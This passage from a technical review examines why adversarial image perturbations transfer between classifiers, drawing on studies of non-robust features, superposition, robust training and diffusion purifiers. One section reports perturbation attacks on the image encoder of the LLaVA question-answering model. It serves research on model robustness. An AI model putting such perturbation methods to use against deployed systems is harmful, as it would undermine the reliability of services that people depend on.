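The pair of pixels is an extreme case of what *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) calls a non-robust feature. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after an attacker makes the worst change within the budget.

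Suppose an image has two independent pixels. The first averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation with the label is 0.71 for the first pixel and 0.89 for the second, so the second is more useful. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 can reverse the second pixel's correlation to −0.89, while the first pixel's falls only to 0.57.

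If the noise is Gaussian, the most accurate classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical image reaches the decision boundary after a step of about 0.125 along these weights, compared with about 1.0, eight times as far, along the difference between the class averages. Any method that finds the most accurate classifier for these data will find the same weights, up to scale, and so the same adversarial direction. Shifting images along the difference between the class averages could therefore badly underestimate how much vulnerability the data create.

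Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in photographs. They chose a wrong class for each training image, changed the image slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images, using CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

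| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. If the perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned that quirk, which would be absent from the test images.

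The random-label experiments gave higher accuracies but are weaker evidence, because an attack that pushes an image towards "cat" can also make it very slightly more cat-like in ways a person might recognise. With random labels, nothing cancels this signal. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to robust features. With a fixed relabelling, every dog might be labelled "horse", for example, so a network that relied on what a dog looks like would call ordinary dogs horses and score close to zero. The network trained on these labels scored 43.7%, so it must have relied mainly on the perturbations.

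Ilyas and colleagues tested transfer more directly by using a ResNet-50 to make a relabelled set of this fixed kind and training five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This would be expected if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features. But with only five architectures, the pattern could also arise because some designs resemble a ResNet-50 more than others do, for reasons unrelated to the data.

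Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one, a form of distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that it copies the old network's features, but argued that this could help on ordinary images only if the features are useful there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised image classification, with datasets they had built from supervised models. That limits what "useful" means, but transfer experiments also mostly use supervised classifiers.

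Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected usefulness and vulnerability without relabelling any data. They moved images to the nearest point on a class's decision boundary, measured how the boundary curves there, and averaged the results to find the directions of strongest curvature. Then they moved images along one direction at a time and tracked the network's scores. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a pattern that looks like stray gashes made the network classify birds as frogs. Moving along the flattest direction for the "automobile" class left a truck's score largely unchanged.

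The scores rose and fell in much the same way regardless of the starting image, which helps explain why one universal perturbation can fool a network on most photographs. Jetley and colleagues concluded that a network is most vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify images, so making it ignore them would reduce its accuracy. But this conclusion is about a single network, so it explains transfer only if other networks come to use the same directions.

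### Adversarial examples that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network also has adversarial examples that it doesn't share with other networks. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to attack, and ten more from new random weights. His attack changed images to push the first network towards a chosen wrong class while the other ten still classified them correctly. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that he hadn't used in the attack.

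| Attack | Budget | Fools the attacked network | Gives the chosen label on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projected gradient descent | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary projected gradient descent | ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack hardly lost any strength, but transfer almost vanished. Avoiding what ten networks had in common was enough to avoid fooling an eleventh that the attack had no access to, so the shared part must be much the same for every ResNet-18 trained on these images.

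A linear approximation shows how an attack can drop the shared part and lose little of its effect on the attacked network. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part common to all networks and a private part, and that the private parts are perpendicular to the common part and to one another. If the gradients are equally long, the cosine between two of them is the common part's share of the squared length. The cosine of 0.02 that Liu and co-authors measured on ImageNet would then mean that the private part makes up 98% of the squared length. A step of the same length along the private part alone would keep √0.98, or 99%, of the full effect on the attacked network and have no effect on the others. This calculation can't give the CIFAR-10 numbers, but it fits the pattern in the table.

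Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each CIFAR-10 image towards the next class in the list and labelling it as that class. At the ℓ∞ budget, a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly and gave the next class for 40.4%. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly and gave the next class for 75.9%, which means it had learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels. His perturbations therefore contained almost nothing that helps a network classify normal images correctly.

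Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had memorised nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost all test images. So overfitting can create adversarial examples by itself, although he didn't test whether these transfer.

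Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results support a link between useful features and transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful. When they added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that come from useful features from those that come from blind spots in one set of weights, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

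Nakkiran also objected that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can invent a fragile one that has the same value on every natural image and differs only on altered ones, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because it tests which features networks actually learn.

### Source and target trained on different kinds of image

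If the overlap comes from the data, it should shrink when the source and target models are trained on unrelated data. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) allows this comparison, although its aim was a stronger attack. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator, a network that takes any image and returns a perturbed version, to fool a fixed source network. In one experiment the source was ChexNet, which detects disease in chest X-rays and so shares no labels with ImageNet classifiers. The generator was trained on paintings, comics or X-rays and then used to perturb ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of photographs for which each ImageNet network's prediction changed, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness levels.

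| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

When neither the source network nor the generator was trained on photographs or similar images, the perturbations outperformed noise by 17 points on VGG-19 and by about 4 on the other two networks. At a budget of 16, the margins were 28 points on VGG-19 and 9 on each of the others. So the perturbations transfer between domains, but only slightly on two of the three networks.

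Changing the source network made a much bigger difference. A generator trained on paintings against an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.2% of photographs. With ChexNet as the source, the rate was 29.0% at a budget of 10 and only 63.8% at a budget of 32. Both generators were trained on paintings, so the difference comes from the source network. The paper's headline figure of about 99% also comes from generators trained against ImageNet networks. It shows that an attacker doesn't need the target's images, but it doesn't show that networks trained on unrelated data share their errors.

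This evidence favours the data explanation, though the two source networks differ in design as well as in training data. The remaining transfer may occur because networks for photographs and for X-rays both need to detect edges and textures, or because developers often start medical networks from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. It may also not depend on shared features, since a regular pattern may do more damage than noise without exploiting any. A generator trained against a network with random weights would be a stricter baseline than noise.

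### Too many features in too few dimensions

Two papers from 2025 examine whether the overlap comes from how networks store features. A network's layer has a fixed number of dimensions, but the network may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to its own.

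Few features are active at once in ordinary inputs, so the interference usually stays small. An attacker can make it add up by raising many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all 50 by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small models that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features occurred more rarely, the models packed more of them in and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped once, where the features lay in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so there they could only measure indirectly whether robust training reduces it.

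Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, applied the idea to transfer. Their synthetic inputs contain separate evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network stores the evidence for class i along a direction v_i and reads it back along roughly the same direction. To turn class j into class k, the most effective perturbation changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

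$$\delta_i\;\propto\;v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j)$$

Suppose two networks each store three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). One network puts class 3 along (0.71, −0.71), where it overlaps with class 1, and the other puts it along (−0.71, 0.71), where it overlaps with class 2. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises the evidence for class 2, each by one unit, in both networks. But it also lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 units in the first network and raises it by 1.41 in the second. The dot product of the two perturbations is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so they are perpendicular and neither transfers. Rotating all the directions of one network together would not change this result, because only the angles between them matter.

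In experiments with up to 90 classes stored in 30 dimensions, perturbations from projected gradient descent had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ones this formula predicts. Stevinson and colleagues then varied which inputs tended to occur together and compared networks that differed only in their random seed:

- With independent inputs, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
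- When inputs occurred in pairs, the networks kept the two members of each pair perpendicular to limit interference but arranged the rest freely, and 33% transferred.
- When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, nearly every network found the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the data explanation. In the independent condition, both networks learned from the same distribution and needed the same features, yet they shared almost no adversarial examples. The XOR dataset had produced a similar result with two different types of model, but here a different random seed was enough to produce it. In the superposition account, the data still affect the overlap, through which features occur together as well as which ones predict the label.

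The two accounts also explain the relabelling experiment differently. Ilyas and colleagues think the perturbations contain patterns that predict the new label on their own. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of other useful features, from which a new network can still learn. Both accounts predict that the new network will classify ordinary images well, so the experiment can't show which is right.

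Changing a network's width might help show whether the overlap comes from the training data, since a wider layer requires less superposition even if the data stay the same. In the synthetic task, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts once the network had as many dimensions as classes. They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would raise or lower, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16.

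But the wider networks were hardly any more robust. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. On ordinary images it was 57.6% and 89.1%, so the wider network lost a larger share of its correct answers. Superposition in the last layer therefore affects what an attack looks like, but it can't be the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but it is harder to measure because no one knows in advance what the features there are.

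Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes similarly from one seed to the next, which they attribute to the same pairs of classes being hard for the networks to tell apart. When they started from a transformer already trained on ImageNet, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied at random between seeds. Attacks should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks if the arrangement in the last layer governs transfer, but well if shared fragile features do, since the networks all started from the same pretrained weights. Stevinson and colleagues report transfer rates only for the synthetic task, so their results don't settle which prediction is right.

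## Which training choices make two models share more?

In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic tasks, networks trained on the same data could still share almost no adversarial examples, so the data alone doesn't determine how much two models share. The two other choices that researchers have compared most are the architecture and whether to train on adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples seems to matter more, but the size of its effect varies several-fold depending on how transfer is measured.

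### A large change can break a model without a shared direction

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran seven published attacks on a standard ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on three other standard ImageNet networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. All the models classified the 500 original photographs correctly. The table gives the average success on the three targets for projected gradient descent and for the best of the seven attacks, OPS, which transforms the image while it searches for a perturbation.

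| Attacker's goal | ℓ∞ budget | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen wrong label | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS succeeded on at least 95% of photographs in every row against the ResNet-50 itself, so only its transfer to other models declined. Most papers on transfer report the test in the first row. Wang and colleagues think this test overstates how much the networks share, because a large change can damage the picture enough to cause errors in any model.

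If a change unrelated to how the model works gives each of the 999 wrong labels an independent 0.1% chance of overtaking the right one, at least one will do so 63% of the time. A label the attacker chose in advance will almost never overtake the right one. A smaller budget also removes most of these accidental errors. If the scores fluctuate like Gaussian noise, a 0.1% chance corresponds to a fluctuation of about three standard deviations. At a quarter of the budget, the same label would need a fluctuation of about twelve standard deviations.

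But damage can't be the whole explanation. Projected gradient descent, with the same budget of 16/255, fooled the other networks on only 6.2% of photographs. OPS must either find directions that the networks share or do more harm to the picture's content. Its 11.7% success rate with a chosen label suggests that it finds at least some shared directions.

The stricter tests can also mislead, by understating how much two models share. In the linear picture, cutting the budget to a quarter quadruples the gradient alignment needed for transfer, so attacks could transfer between two weakly aligned networks at 16/255 but not at 4/255. A low transfer rate at 4/255 therefore rules out strong alignment but not weak alignment. Requiring the attack to produce a chosen label is stricter still, as Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet.

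### Robust models share more with one another

To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, Wang and colleagues paired the standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 4/255, images made by projected gradient descent on the standard model fooled the robust model 0.4% of the time, and images made on the robust model fooled the standard model 5.6% of the time. The other six attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time from standard to robust and 6.4% from robust to standard, so having the same architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well.

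They then ran the basic attack on four robust classifiers with different architectures. The figures in brackets are white-box results, where the source model is also the target.

| Built on robust | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (32.2%) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | (14.2%) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | (42.0%) | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | (32.4%) |

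The average outside the brackets is 5.8%, about twice the 2.8% that the same attack reached between standard networks. Robust models are also much harder to fool, so Wang and colleagues divide each figure by the white-box success rate on the same target. The results range from 10% to 32% and average about 18%. The same division would barely change the standard networks' 2.8%, because a white-box attack at this budget fools a standard network almost every time.

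These percentages are out of all 500 photographs, whereas Tramèr and colleagues calculate transfer rates using only those that fooled the source. For a standard source the difference is negligible. But the robust ConvNeXt-B was fooled by its own examples only 14.2% of the time, so the 7.4% on ViT-B could mean a transfer rate as high as 52%.

Robust models do seem to share something that standard models lack, even if it affects few images at this budget. In the first column, the robust ResNet-50 misclassified about 7% of images whichever of the other three models was the source. Such similar rates could mean only that the same photographs are difficult for all the robust models, perhaps because they lie so close to the boundary that any change causes an error. But in that case, examples built on the *standard* ResNet-50 with the same budget should have worked too, and they caused errors on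 only 0.4% of images.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same thing in the gradients, using what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. For each colour value of each pixel, the map keeps only the sign of the gradient G, and drops it if the gradient is too small:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } G > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } G < -\tau \\ 0 & \text{if } |G| \le \tau \end{cases}$$

(The paper's equation omits the absolute-value signs, so as written it would give no location the label −1, but the intended definition is clear from the accompanying text.) The threshold τ is 10⁻⁵. Similarity is the cosine between two models' maps for the same image, averaged over 100 images.

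For example, the gradients (0.3, −0.2, 0, 0) and (0.01, −0.5, 0.2, 0) have a cosine of 0.53, while their maps, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 0), have a cosine of 0.82. The map records only which way to push each value, not the strength of each model's response. This suits an ℓ∞ attack, which pushes every value equally far.

The similarity was near zero between two standard classifiers and between a standard and a robust one, but consistently positive between two robust ones. The robust models' maps concentrated on the object in the photograph, while the standard models' maps looked like noise. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, in which robust models' perturbations were the most alike.

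The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers. Adversarial examples built on the robust Swin-B fool it on 32.4% of photographs but fool the robust ConvNeXt-B on 2.2%. At a budget of 16/255, the average transfer rate between robust classifiers rises to 37.2%, which is closer to the subtitle, but the paper warns against relying on untargeted results at that budget.

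OPS did no better than the basic attack on the robust classifiers, averaging 5.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer here comes from the models' similarity rather than the attack's design. But OPS may be a poor attack on robust models, since it fooled its own robust source models on only 4.4% to 17.4% of photographs, while projected gradient descent fooled them on 14.2% to 42.0%.

### Purifiers in front of the same classifier

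The paper's highest transfer figures come from another kind of defence, the purifier, which is meant to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues tested two smoothing filters, JPEG compression, and five diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the image and then use a generative model to remove that noise. An attack that did not account for the purifiers fooled the protected classifier on 5% to 33% of photographs.

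They then attacked through a purifier they chose, a fast diffusion model called DDIM with three denoising steps. Because purification is partly random, each step of the attack averaged the gradient over five runs. At a budget of 4/255, the resulting images fooled the classifier behind the eight other purifiers on 58.0% to 96.2% of photographs. The headline average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier, and the average without that case is 79.5%.

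That is a serious result for anyone who relies on a purifier, but it is limited evidence about independently trained models, because every pipeline ended in the same ResNet-50. The attacker had full access to the classifier and lacked only the right purifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a common classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. When they attacked through one of the smoothing filters, the images fooled the classifier behind that filter every time, but behind DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7% to 8% of the time. So the choice of purifier affects transfer. The experiment doesn't test whether the images would fool a different classifier behind the same purifiers.

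The targeted results suggest that the shared classifier accounts for much of the transfer. With a chosen label and a budget of 16/255, the attack through DDIM still had an average success rate of 82.3%. Under the same conditions, the best attack between separate standard networks reached 11.7%. One would expect this gap if sharing a classifier keeps the chosen label in the same place every time.

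The researchers say they kept only images that every system classified correctly, but their table gives accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% on unaltered images behind the purifiers. For the purifier with 87.0% accuracy, up to 13 points of the error may therefore have nothing to do with the attack.

Sensitivity maps also mean something different for purifiers, because many purifiers have no usable gradient. The researchers instead add random noise to the image and watch the output. A location gets +1 if the output still varies with the noise, −1 if the purifier always shifts it the same way, and 0 if hardly any change remains. All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity, but this could be due to chance. Two maps that each assigned −1 to a random 80% of locations and +1 to the rest would have a cosine of about 0.36. And since +1 no longer refers to a direction, even perfect agreement would only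 mean that the purifiers leave the same pixels open to attack.

### Answering questions about images

The third experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder turns a picture into numbers, which a small connecting network passes to its language model. Wang and colleagues changed only the encoder, using CLIP's standard encoder and three versions of it (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) that researchers had made robust by further training. The percentages are the share of wrong answers among questions that every version had answered correctly before the attack.

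| Built on | Tried on | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | Robust encoders | 0.0–0.6% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Robust encoders | Standard encoder | 0.8–2.4% | 28.2–31.0% |
| Robust encoders | Other robust encoders | 6.0–11.8% | 23.8–34.8% |
| Robust encoders | Themselves | 12.8–13.8% | 33.2–35.8% |

Examples built on FARE fooled the SimCLIP version 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for examples built on SimCLIP itself. Relative to white-box success, this is the strongest transfer between robust models in the paper. The shared language model may have helped, as the shared classifier did with purifiers. Both robust encoders were also derived from the standard encoder, which may have helped too, although examples built on the standard encoder hardly affected them.

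In the first row, a perturbation of 16/255 built on the standard encoder changed fewer than 1% of answers when the encoder was robust, so a large perturbation is not enough by itself to break these systems. Its appearance also matters. A perturbation that works on a robust model usually alters the visible object, and at 16/255 it could mislead other models simply by making the object harder to recognise.

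Wang and colleagues explain why attacks transfer better from robust models to standard ones than the other way around by how much of the image each model is sensitive to. A robust model is sensitive to only a few pixels, so an attack on it has to change those, and a standard model is usually sensitive to them as well. An attack on a standard model can change pixels across the whole image, and most of those changes have little effect on a robust model.

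### Do robust models make better source models?

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) examined this question in a larger study, *Defense That Attacks*. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures on adversarial examples and took standard versions of the same architectures from a public library. The transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. The attack, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and uses momentum between steps.

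The study reports the targets' accuracy on the altered images. The robust targets started with lower accuracy, so the last column of the table shows the drop as a share of the original accuracy, calculated from the results for individual pairs.

| Source | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
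| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust sources did more harm to both kinds of target. Their advantage was modest against standard targets (66% to 58%) and very large against robust ones. The ordering matches what Wang and colleagues found with smaller changes.

The last figure comes from attacks with changes of 16/255, eight times as large as the 2/255 that Awad and colleagues trained their robust models to withstand. A white-box attack at 5/255 already cut these models' accuracy to between 3% and 13%, so at 16/255 they are effectively not robust. The result therefore doesn't mean that robust models are easily fooled by attacks built on one another within the range they were trained for. The robust convolutional networks also shared one training recipe, while the standard ones came from a library with more varied recipes, and a common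 recipe might account for some of the extra transfer.

To explain the pattern, Awad and colleagues compared which pixels influenced the standard and robust versions of one network. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the legs will impair any model that relies on legs to recognise an ostrich. The explanation is plausible, but it makes a shared adversarial direction harder to distinguish from ordinary damage to the picture, and the results of an untargeted attack at 16/255 can't separate the two.

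A targeted attack has to do more than damage the original object's features, because blurring an ostrich's legs doesn't turn it into a particular other object. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested targeted attacks using a series of ResNet-50s trained to resist ℓ2 changes of different sizes. With each network as the source, the researchers tried to make 1,000 ImageNet photographs pass as randomly chosen classes, within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

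| ℓ2 budget in the source's training | Average of eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 43% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

All the targets were standard models. A training budget of 0.1 is tiny, an average change of less than a tenth of one brightness level if each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Yet it made attacks on ViT more than eight times as successful. CLIP is a striking case because its developers did not train it to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes.

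Against convolutional targets, attack success rose with the source's robustness up to a training budget of about 0.1, then fell steadily. The researchers suggest that a very robust source does not rely on the fragile patterns that standard networks use, so an attack on it leaves those patterns unchanged. When the target was robust, success kept rising with the source's robustness, and standard sources were almost useless.

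The researchers also tested whether the networks share many features or just a few vulnerable ones. They altered one photograph until the source's last hidden layer responded as it did to a different photograph, then measured the cosine similarity between the two photographs' features in another network. With VGG16 as the other network, the similarity was 0.33 for a standard source, 0.53 for a source trained at 0.1 and 0.33 for one trained at 5. With EfficientNet-B4, the figures were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.07. Unrelated photographs may already have similar features in some networks, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing sources within each network. The same rise and fall appeared in all twelve networks tested.

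Because the standard sources did so poorly in this test, the researchers concluded that two standard networks don't necessarily share many features, even when both are convolutional. A slightly robust network shares features with all the standard networks. Training one model against very small adversarial changes to its inputs can therefore increase how much it shares with models trained the standard way.

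Much of the gap between the 43% for standard sources and the 11.7% average for Wang and colleagues' best targeted attack from a ResNet-50 may come from the choice of targets. The 2021 average covers older convolutional networks, whereas the 2026 average covers two transformers and a recent convolutional design. On their respective ViTs, the figures were 3.9% in 2021 and 10.6% in 2026. The attacks also differed, with 300 steps in 2021 and ten in 2026. A single transfer figure for "standard networks" would therefore be misleading.

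### How much does architecture matter?

In the pairwise results of *Defense That Attacks*, adversarial examples transferred clearly better between robust models of the same architecture family. Examples made on robust convolutional networks reduced the average accuracy of other robust convolutional networks to 9.0%, but reduced that of a robust vision transformer only to 19.3%. Examples made on a robust transformer reduced the robust convolutional networks' average accuracy to 23.8%. In the only pair of robust transformers, accuracy fell to 6.9% (the paper's text gives 11.95%, but its results table does not support that number).

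When the source and target models belong to the same architecture family, attacks can transfer better from a standard source than from a robustly trained one. A standard DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy on adversarial examples made with a standard DenseNet-121, and 12.0% on those made with a robust DenseNet-121. The standard source also produced stronger attacks from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and from the smallest vision transformer to a larger one. Awad and colleagues attribute this to closely related models learning similar features, including the fragile ones that robust training would discard. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard source, but a robust source is usually better when the family is unknown.

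The robust classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked at 4/255 don't show this pattern. Examples built on the robust ResNet-50 fooled the other convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, on only 1.4% of photographs, and the transformer ViT-B on 8.4%. But with only four models and such low rates, differences in how vulnerable each target is could easily hide a family effect.

In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) compared how well adversarial perturbations transfer within and between model families on CIFAR-10. The paper mainly proposes a new form of robust training, in which a classifier learns to resist a second network that can perturb any image, rather than a separate attack on each image. The second network is penalized more for larger perturbations, but their size has no fixed limit. For the transfer test, they trained this network against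 one ResNet-18 and gave the perturbed images to four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers. Models within each family differed only in their training settings.

The source model, a ResNet, misclassified 2,336 of 9,085 perturbed images. The other ResNets misclassified 82% to 91% of those 2,336, and the transformers misclassified 73% to 81%. When the source and a target model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 52% to 63% of the time if the target was a ResNet and 43% to 46% if it was a transformer. The researchers describe transfer as much stronger within the ResNet family.

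The difference is consistent but smaller than that description suggests, because the ResNets misclassified more of the perturbed images overall. One ResNet misclassified 58% of *all* the perturbed images, so it would have shared 58% of the source's errors by chance alone. It actually shared 91%, or 1.6 times as many. The transformer with the highest overlap misclassified 51% of all the perturbed images and shared 81% of the source's errors, which is also a ratio of 1.6. By that measure, the source's errors predict a transformer's errors about as well as a ResNet's. The agreement on wrong labels is better evidence of a family effect.

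The counts also include images that the models got wrong before any perturbation. The source model misclassified 7.6% of the original images, or about 690, so up to 30% of its 2,336 errors may not be adversarial. Some of those images are probably hard for every model. The drop in accuracy is less sensitive to this problem, and it was also larger for the ResNets (39 to 56 points, compared with 25 to 40).

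Evidence from a different task suggests that the relevant similarity may be more specific than "convolutional" or "transformer". *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) attacked models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and label what has changed. Most perturbations lost more than half their effect on a second model. Transfer was strongest from CPGNet to BGSNet, which use the same type of encoder, at 26.59%. In the reverse direction it was 12.76%. Perturbations transferred little between two convolutional models in the same comparison.

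## Does a retrained or fine-tuned model inherit its ancestor's adversarial examples?

When developers replace a model, the new version nearly always keeps something from the old one. If they retrain from new random weights, it keeps only the training data. Fine-tuning (further training, usually on new data) starts from the old weights. Pruning (deleting the least important weights) and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) keep most of what the weights encode. In distillation, a new network keeps only the old one's outputs, which it learns to reproduce.

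A linear approximation gives a rough prediction for each case. As before, suppose a network's gradient is the sum of a common part, shared by all networks trained for the task, and a private part, which depends on the network's own weights. The common part should survive any retraining on similar data, so the prediction depends on how much of the private part survives.

Retraining a model from new random weights should entirely replace the part of its adversarial subspace that other networks don't share. This fits Nakkiran's finding that adversarial examples designed to avoid what other networks had in common almost never produced the target label on a newly trained network.

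Fine-tuning should keep much of the part of a model's gradient that unrelated networks don't share, so adversarial examples too small to fool an unrelated network should often fool a descendant. Suppose each of two models has its decision boundary at a distance of 1 along its own gradient. If their gradient alignment is 0.02, as between Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, a step along the first model's gradient must have length 50 to cross the second model's boundary. If the second model is instead a fine-tuned copy of the first, and half of the gradient's squared length survives fine-tuning, the alignment is 0.5 and a step of length 2 is enough.

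A distilled network usually starts from new random weights, so it can inherit adversarial examples specific to the old network only by learning from that network's outputs. Somepalli and colleagues found that distillation usually makes two networks' decision regions more alike, but they didn't test adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their boundary measurements on MNIST with an undefended network as the source and an adversarially trained one as the target. In the adversarial direction, the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.63, compared with 0.32 when the target was undefended. The source's boundary was 1.64 from the image, so the defended network's boundary was at most 2.27 away on average. A step of length 5 is more than twice as long as needed to cross a boundary at that distance.

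Yet defended networks often seemed to resist white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. The defence leaves the boundary roughly where it was but makes the gradient useless for finding it. Suppose the two-pixel source model now rounds each pixel to two decimal places before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the example (0.47, 0.54), made on the version without rounding, still scores −0.05 and is still classified as B.

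Adversarial training on one-step examples can also cause gradient masking, as it did with Inception v3. The network can lower its training loss by learning a gradient that sends the single step in the wrong direction. Mądry and colleagues proposed training on multi-step examples, which makes this harder because the attack recomputes the gradient after each step.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which used stronger training, small perturbations built on a standard ResNet-50 almost never fooled a robust one. The small shift that Tramèr and colleagues measured therefore doesn't describe adversarial training in general.

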